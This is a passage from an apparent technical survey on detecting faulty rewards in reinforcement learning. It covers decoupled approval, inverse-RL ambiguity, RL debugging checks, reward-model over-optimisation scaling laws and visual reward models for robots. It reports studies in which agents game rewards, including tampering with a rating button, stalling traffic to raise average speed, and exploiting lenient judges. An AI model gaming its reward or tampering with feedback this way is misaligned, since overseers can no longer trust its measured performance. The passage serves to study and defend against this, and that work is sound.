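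If the number of corrupt states is limited, the damage can be reduced without finding the bug. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld with four good cells, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt cell with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An ordinary Q-learning agent averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. A quantilising agent averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in true reward, although its true reward varied widely between runs. Comparing only the observed rewards would therefore have slightly favoured the Q-learning agent, despite its much lower true reward.

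To find out which rewards are wrong, the agent needs reports it can check against each other. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other report can contradict a corrupt state's high reward. With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ can also receive a report $\hat{R}_s(s')$ about the reward of a different state $s'$. The report might come from a supervisor who evaluates a recorded situation later, or from a story about what people value.

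The paper's smallest example has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the ordinary setting, the agent observes a reward of 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes rewards for both states from each state, and each time it sees 0 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$. The table lists which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

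| True rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Corrupt states needed, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $s_2$ | Both |
| (0, 1) | None | None |
| (1, 0) | Both | Both |
| (1, 1) | $s_1$ | Both |

At most one state can be corrupt, so ordinary feedback rules out only (1, 0) and leaves three possibilities. Decoupled feedback leaves only (0, 1), so that must be the true pair.

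Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. If at most $q$ states give wrong reports, an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time provided that, for every state, it can get a report from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, most of the reports are right. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets a report on each state's reward from only one state, so the condition holds only when that state is known to be safe or no state is corrupt.

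The majority vote works if corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, as with a faulty sensor, but not if every report repeats the same mistake. The boat-race scoring program, for example, would report the same points for the lagoon's targets from any other part of the course. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way. Human evaluators are a more independent source, though they can also all miss the same problem.

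Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into working algorithms in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating. Suppose one available action is pressing a button that adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. Under ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 extra points, so the agent learns to press it. Under decoupled approval, the bonus goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average it favours no action. In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper and the decoupled ones did not. The proof that decoupling works assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating in a given state and that the supervisor's ratings are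 otherwise accurate. Uesato and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem as the reason they need some such assumption.

Outside checks can also correct for a reward that is already causing trouble. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers for correctness and adjusted each update to make the hacks they found less likely. Auditing all accepted answers raised correctness on test prompts from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter still raised it to 95.2%. The audits were always right, which is easy to arrange for digit replacement but much harder for most work people want done.

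### Can behaviour replace the reward?

If the written reward is suspect, one alternative is to ignore it and infer what people want from what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It runs into a very similar problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe using a planner $p$, a function that turns a person's reward function $R$ into their behaviour $\pi$:

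$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and has to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. So without assumptions about how people plan, even perfect knowledge of their behaviour does not narrow down what they want.

Suppose a warehouse worker always moves packed orders to a safe shelf before clearing a table. The worker may want the orders intact and plan well, or may want them smashed and plan so badly that they do the opposite every time. If a planner and reward $(p, R)$ fit the behaviour, so do $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. This is the same problem as in the mirror world, except that the planner is reversed instead of the corruption function.

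Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. Reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the two accounts are about equally simple. Some useless accounts are probably simpler than the right one, such as one in which the worker wants nothing and just follows a fixed routine. This is a conjecture, because it relies on informal evidence that human biases are complicated. The reversal argument is much firmer. Since people do read each other's motives successfully, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These assumptions concern what others want and how rational they are.

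Even when a demonstrator means well, the demonstrations are ambiguous if an unknown share of the observations is wrong. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example with a single decision, where the recorded choices favour one action 70% of the time and are spread over others the remaining 30%. The expert may always choose the favoured action and the recording may be wrong 30% of the time, or the recording may be accurate and the expert's choices may vary.

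Assuming a particular planner makes the problem much easier. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several standard models. One is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on the actions' long-term value. If that model is correct, behaviour determines the reward up to two changes. One, potential shaping, replaces the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with

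$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Neither affects which policies are better than which, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

Two rewards that fit a person's behaviour equally well can favour different actions once the environment changes. Suppose that a box put on a worn shelf stays in place half the time and falls half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for staying and 0 for falling, so the person's behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the shelf is mended so that the box stays 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and 1.8, and the two rewards may now favour different actions.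 Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as their distance measure allows.

The assumed planner also has to be almost exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that an arbitrarily small mistake about the person's discount factor, or about how the environment works, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is roughly correct. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, Skalse and Abate cannot rule out an error of about 0.5, at which the inferred and true rewards are nearly unrelated. These are worst-case results, so inference may still work well on many real tasks. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the failures, but whoever chooses that set must already know enough about the person's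 goals to include the right reward.

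## Faults that metrics and tests can find without anyone watching

The proofs about corrupt rewards concern a detector that knows nothing about the task. Engineers always know a little about it, such as that a penalty should lower the score, or that a car should receive less reward for crashing than for staying parked. Once someone has written these facts down, a program can test the reward against them and catch many objective bugs. Some of these bugs are execution faults. In others, the code matches the specification, but arithmetic shows that the specified reward favours the wrong behaviour.

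Few of these faults crash the program. Walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, an appendix to an online course, points out that training can finish normally with the reward's sign reversed or the ends of episodes marked wrongly, but the policy learns the wrong thing. The table lists seven common faults, with the usual signature of each and a test that can confirm it.

| Fault | Mechanism | Signature | Confirming test |
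|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error | The code adds a penalty or subtracts a bonus | A component that should be negative is positive, or the reverse | Score one good and one bad attempt written by hand |
| Dominating component | One term varies so much that it decides which attempts score best | Total reward rises while another component falls | Rank the same attempts without the large term |
| Reward never reached | No attempt earns anything, so none looks better than another | Average reward and spread both stay at zero | Score a known solution |
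| Saturated reward | Nearly every attempt earns the maximum | Average near the maximum, spread near zero | Score some deliberately bad attempts |
| Wrong episode end | The code counts value after a real end, or treats a time limit as a real end | Value estimates stay far from actual returns, or many attempts stop exactly at the limit | Step through one attempt that finishes and one that runs out of time |
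| Entropy collapse | The policy commits to one kind of attempt before trying others | Entropy falls to near zero early in training | Sample many answers to one prompt and count the distinct ones |
| Exploding KL divergence | Large updates carry the policy far from the starting model | KL divergence climbs steeply, often before reward falls | Restart from an earlier copy with smaller updates |

A crude test catches several of these faults before training starts. The guide recommends running 100 attempts with random actions and 100 with a simple hand-written policy that does the task poorly but better than chance. If the hand-written policy doesn't score clearly higher, the environment or the reward probably has a bug.

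Entropy collapse and exploding KL divergence are usually faults of learning, not of the reward, though a badly scaled reward can cause both. Walkinglabs advises stopping an update when KL divergence exceeds twice its target, because reward tends to drop only after the policy has deteriorated. But no single KL value is healthy for every run. The RLHF Book's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a run of the open language model OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, reward climbed while KL divergence rose and then wandered, which the lecture describes as a healthy shape. Low entropy is ambiguous too, since a policy that has found the only right answer will give it every time.

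Software can sometimes counter entropy collapse without human help. Adaptive entropy control, a method included in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, adds a bonus for varied output whenever average entropy falls to a target that a person must choose, and adjusts the bonus after each update.

### Rewards that never vary

A reward that no attempt reaches and a reward that every attempt reaches have the same effect on GRPO, because its updates depend on differences within a group of answers. Suppose each answer passes a test with probability $p$, independently of the others. With eight answers per prompt, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, all eight score alike with probability

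$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

If each answer passes with probability $p$, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same score is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 92% at $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$. At either extreme, only about one prompt in thirteen still helps train the policy. The trainer logs the share of groups with identical scores, and the average reward shows whether the answers are all failing or all passing.

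An average score near the maximum can mean that the policy has mastered a sound test or that it is passing a test that also accepts wrong answers. Running the test on deliberately wrong answers can reveal the second case, but only for the kinds of wrong answer that someone thought to include.

### Where an attempt ends

Many algorithms estimate the value of a step as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The second term should be zero after a real ending, because there is no next state. Suppose a robot falls down a stairwell, which ends the attempt with a penalty of 10, and the code mistakenly adds the discounted value of the next attempt's starting position. If that position has a value of 6 and the discount factor is 0.95, the fall counts as −10 + 5.7 = −4.3, less than half the actual penalty. To check for such errors, engineers can freeze the policy and train only the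 value estimates on a fixed batch of attempts. If the estimates don't approach the actual returns, the handling of endings is one of the first things to check.

When a language model's answer hits the length limit, it usually breaks off before its conclusion, so a program that checks the final answer gives it zero even if the reasoning was going well. Hugging Face's trainer sets the limit at 256 tokens by default, which is short for a mathematical argument. The trainer can leave cut-off answers out of the update, but does not do so by default. Engineers can spot the problem from the logged share of answers that reach the limit.

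### A component that swamps the others

Suppose a language model learning mathematics earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0.05 points for each numbered step in its working, which the designers added to encourage clear explanations. Its average rewards might develop like this:

| Training step | Correct answer | Numbered steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
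| 400 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 600 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.20 |

An engineer who plots only total reward sees it grow more than fivefold. Plotting each reward component separately shows that accuracy has halved and that the average answer has grown from 4 numbered steps to 60.

Suppose a correct answer has 10 steps and earns a reward of 1.5, while a wrong answer has 40 steps and earns 2. In a group of just these two, the mean reward is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the update formula gives the correct answer an advantage of −1 and the wrong one +1. The designers could have predicted this before training, because 20 extra steps earn as much as a correct answer and nothing limits the number of steps.

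A component's influence depends on how much it varies between attempts, not on how large it is. A bonus of 100 points for every answer would inflate the total but cancel out of every advantage. A tiny component can dominate when the others stop varying. If three answers score 1 and a fourth scores 0.99 because of a formatting slip, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the fourth had scored 0. Once nearly all answers are correct, formatting could therefore determine most of the updates. Hugging Face's trainer logs each component's standard deviation along with its average, which makes this easier to see.

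The trainer can also normalise each component before adding them. In the two-answer example, the components would then cancel, so training would stop favouring the wrong answer but wouldn't favour the correct one either. The designers still have to decide how much clarity is worth relative to correctness.

### Rewards for going in circles

When the main reward comes too rarely to learn from, designers often add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for apparent progress. If the warehouse robot earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards the packing table and loses nothing for moving away, it can roll a metre forward and back indefinitely, earning 1 point per round trip without delivering the box. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes loops like this as a common loophole in reinforcement learning.

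Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy in 1999. The designers give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the table, and pay the following amount for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is the potential shaping that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover from behaviour. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted payments add up to

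$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without discounting, the robot's round trip earns nothing, since the metre back costs exactly what the metre forward earned. If the designers also set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, a completed attempt's total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. No policy can change that amount, so the shaping leaves the best policy as it was.

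In a small simulator, a program can search for circular exploits by checking every possible move for loops with a positive total reward. If the task is to reach a goal and stop, any such loop is suspect, because a policy might earn more by never finishing. The test is less conclusive for a race. In the gridworld version of the boat race, a full lap and the two-cell shuffle are both loops with a positive total reward, and identifying which one is the bug requires knowing what the designers wanted.

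### Sanity checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of which they examined in detail. Four of the checks can show that a reward is wrong. They examine whether it includes shaping that could change the best policy, whether it ranks outcomes as people would, how much risk it allows, and whether a trained policy has found a loophole. The other four only give grounds for suspicion. They look for rewards that omit an outcome that matters, count the same outcome twice, were designed by trial and error, or were published without a full description of the problem.

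At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. The researchers studied the publications behind eight of these in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

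Knox and colleagues checked how the rewards rank outcomes by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total. The check did not require training a policy or watching it drive.

The risk check goes further, by calculating how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points and a parked car earns 0. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points for progress and pays a penalty of 200, for a total of −150, so this reward passes the ranking check. If $p$ is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking are equally good when

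$$100p - 150(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 0.6$. The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly two trips in five end in a crash, or about one crash every 20 kilometres. For the balance to fall at one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.

The two rewards that passed the ranking check failed this one. Under all nine rewards, the acceptable crash rate was higher than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest reward, it was 2,000 times that estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

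Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a huge penalty can teach a policy to stay parked early in training, but they see this as a problem for the training method. Engineers could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the trained policy behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published work, since designers would have noticed and removed them. But a reward tuned this way may fail with longer training or in conditions that nobody tried. Only one of the ten publications examined in detail fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so readers of the others could not repeat these calculations without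 asking the researchers.

The ranking and risk checks need human judgement only once, when the designers specify that a crash is worse than staying parked and how much risk they will accept. Once they have encoded these requirements, a program can repeat both checks whenever anyone changes the reward.

### One behaviour with two causes

If an environment is small enough, a program can calculate the best possible policy and show exactly which behaviour earns the most reward. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) did this for a teaching tool built on a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.1 points for each step before the last, and 10 points for entering either of two pits, which end the episode. Students can change these numbers and retrain the agent. Jueng calculated the best policy by value iteration, which repeatedly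 updates each cell's value from its neighbours' values until the values stop changing.

The goal is eight steps away and the nearest pit is four. With a discount factor of 0.95, the route to the goal is worth

$$0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) \approx 6.38$$

while the route to a pit that pays $R$ is worth

$$0.95^3 R - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

The two are equal at $R \approx 7.774$, the same threshold that Jueng found numerically. If the pit gives a higher reward than this, the best policy is to fall in.

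With the pit reward at +5, the agent ended up in a pit on all ten random seeds. Jueng admits to first misreading this as reward hacking, but it was a failure of exploration. A pit was worth only about 4.0, compared with 6.38 for the goal. However, the agent kept reaching the nearby pit, which ended the episode before it could discover the goal. With the pit reward at +20, a pit was worth 16.86, and on all ten seeds the agent again learned to fall in. This time, falling in was the best policy for a badly written reward.

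The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the two cases need different repairs. At +20, a better learning algorithm would only find the pit more reliably, so the reward has to change. At +5, more exploration could solve the problem without any change to the reward. Giving 5 points for falling into a pit is still an odd choice, and restoring the penalty would probably help too. But an engineer who blames the reward for every bad behaviour will waste time rewriting rewards that already rank the right outcome highest.

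Nobody can calculate the best policy for a large simulator or a language model, but Knox and colleagues' loophole check is a partial substitute. An engineer takes a recorded attempt, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the two scores. In the grid with the pit at +5, the agent's undiscounted return is 4.7 and the route to the goal would earn 9.3, so the learning is at fault. With the pit at +20, the agent earns 19.7, more than the route to the goal would, so the reward is at fault. The check only works once someone has recognised the behaviour as bad and knows what the agent should have done instead.

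### A bug that left the curves normal

Some execution faults don't show up in the usual curves. One of Bajaj's main examples is a bug in Hugging Face's TRL library that affected the KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving too far from its starting model.

The policy often learns from answers that a slightly older version of it produced. Those answers can still be used to estimate the current policy's KL divergence if each token is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight language model, uses a separate ratio for each token. Under one setting, the TRL library used a single average ratio for the whole answer, a bug that the report's specification exposed.

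Suppose an answer has two fragments, with KL estimates of 0.4 and 0.1 and ratios of 2 and 0.5. The correct total is 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85. TRL's sequence setting averages the logarithms of the ratios, which gives an average ratio of 1 and a total of 0.5. If the KL estimates were swapped, the correct total would be 0.4, but the faulty code would still give 0.5. The penalty can therefore be too weak or too strong, and the total alone doesn't reveal the error.

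The normal curves Bajaj reports are not very surprising. *DeepSeek-V3.2* introduced the correction to remove a bias in a widely used KL estimate, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that GRPO in practice usually leaves out the ratio. Many runs that train well therefore already use a slightly wrong KL gradient.

Bajaj says the bug affected every GRPO run that used TRL's sequence-level setting, but Hugging Face's documentation suggests that it affected far fewer. The correction and the KL penalty are both off by default, and the recommended configuration for sequence-level training also sets the penalty to zero. In a run that uses the sequence-level setting, the penalty and the correction together, though, the bug corrupts updates even when the answers are fresh. Every ratio is then 1 and the penalty has the right value, but its gradient is still wrong, because the gradient depends on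 how each fragment's own ratio changes as the weights change. Bajaj's formula for the correct ratio also differs from DeepSeek's, because it divides by the probability under the starting model rather than under the older policy.

A small automatic test could have caught the bug by comparing the code's result on the two-fragment example with a figure worked out by hand. A test with only one fragment would have passed, because the average of one ratio is the ratio itself. A test run just after the policy had produced its answers, when every ratio is 1, would also have passed if it checked only the size of the penalty and not its gradient. To write a test that catches the bug, an engineer has to know the published formula and choose a case where the faulty code gives a different result, but doesn't need to know what the model is for.

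Once engineers know about a silent fault, they can often build a check for it into the training software. Language-model training commonly uses one program to generate answers and another to update the weights, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text because their numerical precision differs. This mismatch biases the updates and can make training unstable. When Hugging Face's trainer uses vLLM to generate answers, it now compares the two sets of probabilities and by default leaves out answers whose ratio exceeds 3.

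## Checking the reward against a second measure

Some wrong rewards pass every test of the code and the arithmetic because the program correctly computes what the designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. The main automatic test for such a reward is to score the same behaviour in a second way and check whether the two scores diverge. In the gridworld boat race, the second score was a hidden count of clockwise movement, which stayed near zero while the arrow reward rose.

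Let $W(t)$ be the average written reward at training step $t$, and $S(t)$ the average second measure of the same behaviour, on the same scale. The gap is

$$G(t) = W(t) - S(t)$$

A large gap between the two scores may only mean that one scorer is stricter, so changes in the gap matter more than its size. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies language models trained on an AI judge's scores, has a stronger judge from a different model family score the policy's answers every 20 training steps. It points out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve up or down, but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. The argument doesn't cover biases whose effect changes during training. For example, if the second judge gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, the second curve may fall even though the answers are improving.

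The test works if the second measure does not share the reward's fault and is closer to the intended objective where the reward goes wrong. RLinf's success rate fails this condition when it depends on the same check as the reward. Scoring new prompts with the old verifier also fails it, as the digit-replacement experiment showed. Developers also have to keep the second measure out of training, because if they add it to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes too.

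A second measure avoids the limit set by the no-free-lunch theorem by adding information that the observed reward lacks. Someone has to supply that information, for instance by writing hidden tests or programming a success flag.

A gap between the two measures on a single rollout is weak evidence of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examines whether models that learned to hack in a simple training environment also hack on more realistic programming tasks, which have visible and hidden tests. It warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself show reward hacking, since a genuine attempt can, for example, miss an unusual case. The study therefore counts a hack only after an AI monitor has examined the solution along with both sets of tests.

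### Over-optimising a learned reward

Human judgements would make a good second measure for a language model, but collecting them throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and used most of these choices to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

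They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the gold score first rises and then falls. Setting the derivative of the first to zero puts the peak at

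$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and the proxy score grows by 0.6 for each unit of $d$. (Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.) Training would then go like this:

| KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
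| 64 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 7.3 | 0.00 |

An engineer who tracks only reward and KL divergence sees just the first two columns. Both rise steadily, even after the gold score peaks at a divergence of 20, and by the last row the gold score has lost all its improvement. The formula could locate the peak, but fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores. A safe KL value for one optimisation method also doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

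For a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

It is less obvious why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score would then bring, on average, this many points of gold score:

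$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varied as much as the gold score, the gain would be only half a point, but progress would never reverse. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep giving them higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

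The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. But the gold model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and what they actually want.

### What later work changed

The curve can fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4's judgements as the second measure, the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

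Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but not by what rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the data contain $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the gain in true quality is at most

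$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any others. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, so the gain grows very slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%.

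Developers should therefore let the limit $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Because they don't know $p$ for a real dataset, they can use this rule to decide how fast to raise the limit as data accumulate, but they still need a second measure to decide where to set it.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score that the smallest proxy could reach. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better for larger proxies trained on noise-free choices. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the rule is untested in full reinforcement learning.

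Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the training judge's mistakes during their runs with rubric-based rewards. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three judges on the stronger panel rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the newly credited improvements were mistakes by the training judge. It often accepted an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

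A separate medical benchmark confirmed that quality was declining. Under the weak judge, the policy's benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

### Abrupt changes

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth enough that an engineer with a few gold scores could project where the peak will come, but projection doesn't always work. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators (road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They trained policies of different sizes on each reward and also scored them on the true reward. Under five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as policies became more capable. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly at a particular model size, which they call a phase transition.

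In one traffic simulation, a policy controls cars that are joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but the faulty reward is average speed. Small policies merge, which slows the other cars slightly, but larger policies stop on the slip road and never merge. Suppose ten cars all drive at 20 metres per second when the controlled car merges. If it stops instead, the other nine can drive at 25, which raises the average speed to 22.5 even though the tenth car never finishes its journey.

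Checking that the two rewards usually agree would not have ruled out such failures. In every case Pan and colleagues tested except the motorway one, the faulty and true rewards had a clear positive correlation across rollouts, even for the policy with the highest faulty reward. Longer training could also cause the problem. In the Atari game, both rewards improved at first, but then the true reward fell while the faulty one kept rising. An engineer who checks the second measure on a small model, or early in a run, therefore has to check it again later.

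When no true reward is available, Pan and colleagues suggest comparing a new policy with a trusted one that people have verified as acceptable. Their detectors run the new policy and measure how much its action probabilities differ from the trusted policy's in the same situations. Pan and colleagues assessed the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50%.

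The results varied by task. A detector that averaged the differences over a rollout scored 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another that used the range of the differences scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on another traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. The approach also has a basic weakness, since a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better.

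### Perceived and true success

Robots increasingly learn from vision-language models that estimate task progress from camera images. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimates with actual results on 40 tasks. Each robot started with random actions and learned only from the model's estimates. Perceived success was the model's highest progress estimate in an attempt, and true success was the highest reward under a correct measure of the task, both averaged over attempts.

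When perceived and true success are both low, the reward model has usually scored the robot's attempts correctly as failures, but its scores are too flat or noisy to learn from. When perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has found behaviour that the model wrongly scores as success. An engineer can see the first problem in the reward curve, which never rises, but needs the measure of true success to detect the second, because the reward curve looks healthy.

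GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed in the second way. Robots trained on GPT-5's estimates reached a 50% success rate on only seven tasks, and those trained on Gemini's did so on only five. SOLE-R1 is a model of 8 billion parameters trained to compare successive video frames and reason about what has changed. Robots trained on its estimates reached a 50% success rate on 24 tasks, and its failures were more often of the first kind. Much of the difference came from the training data. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 mainly on expert demonstrations, it gave too much credit to scenes that only looked close to the goal, and reward hacking increased substantially.

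### When true success rises too

Even a correct success flag can fail to reveal a fault in the reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The simulator's records, which Robometer does not receive, showed whether the arm had opened the middle drawer, failed by opening the upper one further, or failed in some other way.

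Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the percentage-point changes for each reward. RoboReward-8B is another visual reward model, and the completion reward comes directly from the simulator.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
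| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer comparing Robometer's score with the success rate would see both rise and conclude that the reward was working. The results with the completion reward show that the wrong-drawer failures were avoidable. The problem also occurred on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion reward.

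Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check. On the untrained policy's attempts, its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.850. But it barely distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUROC of 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

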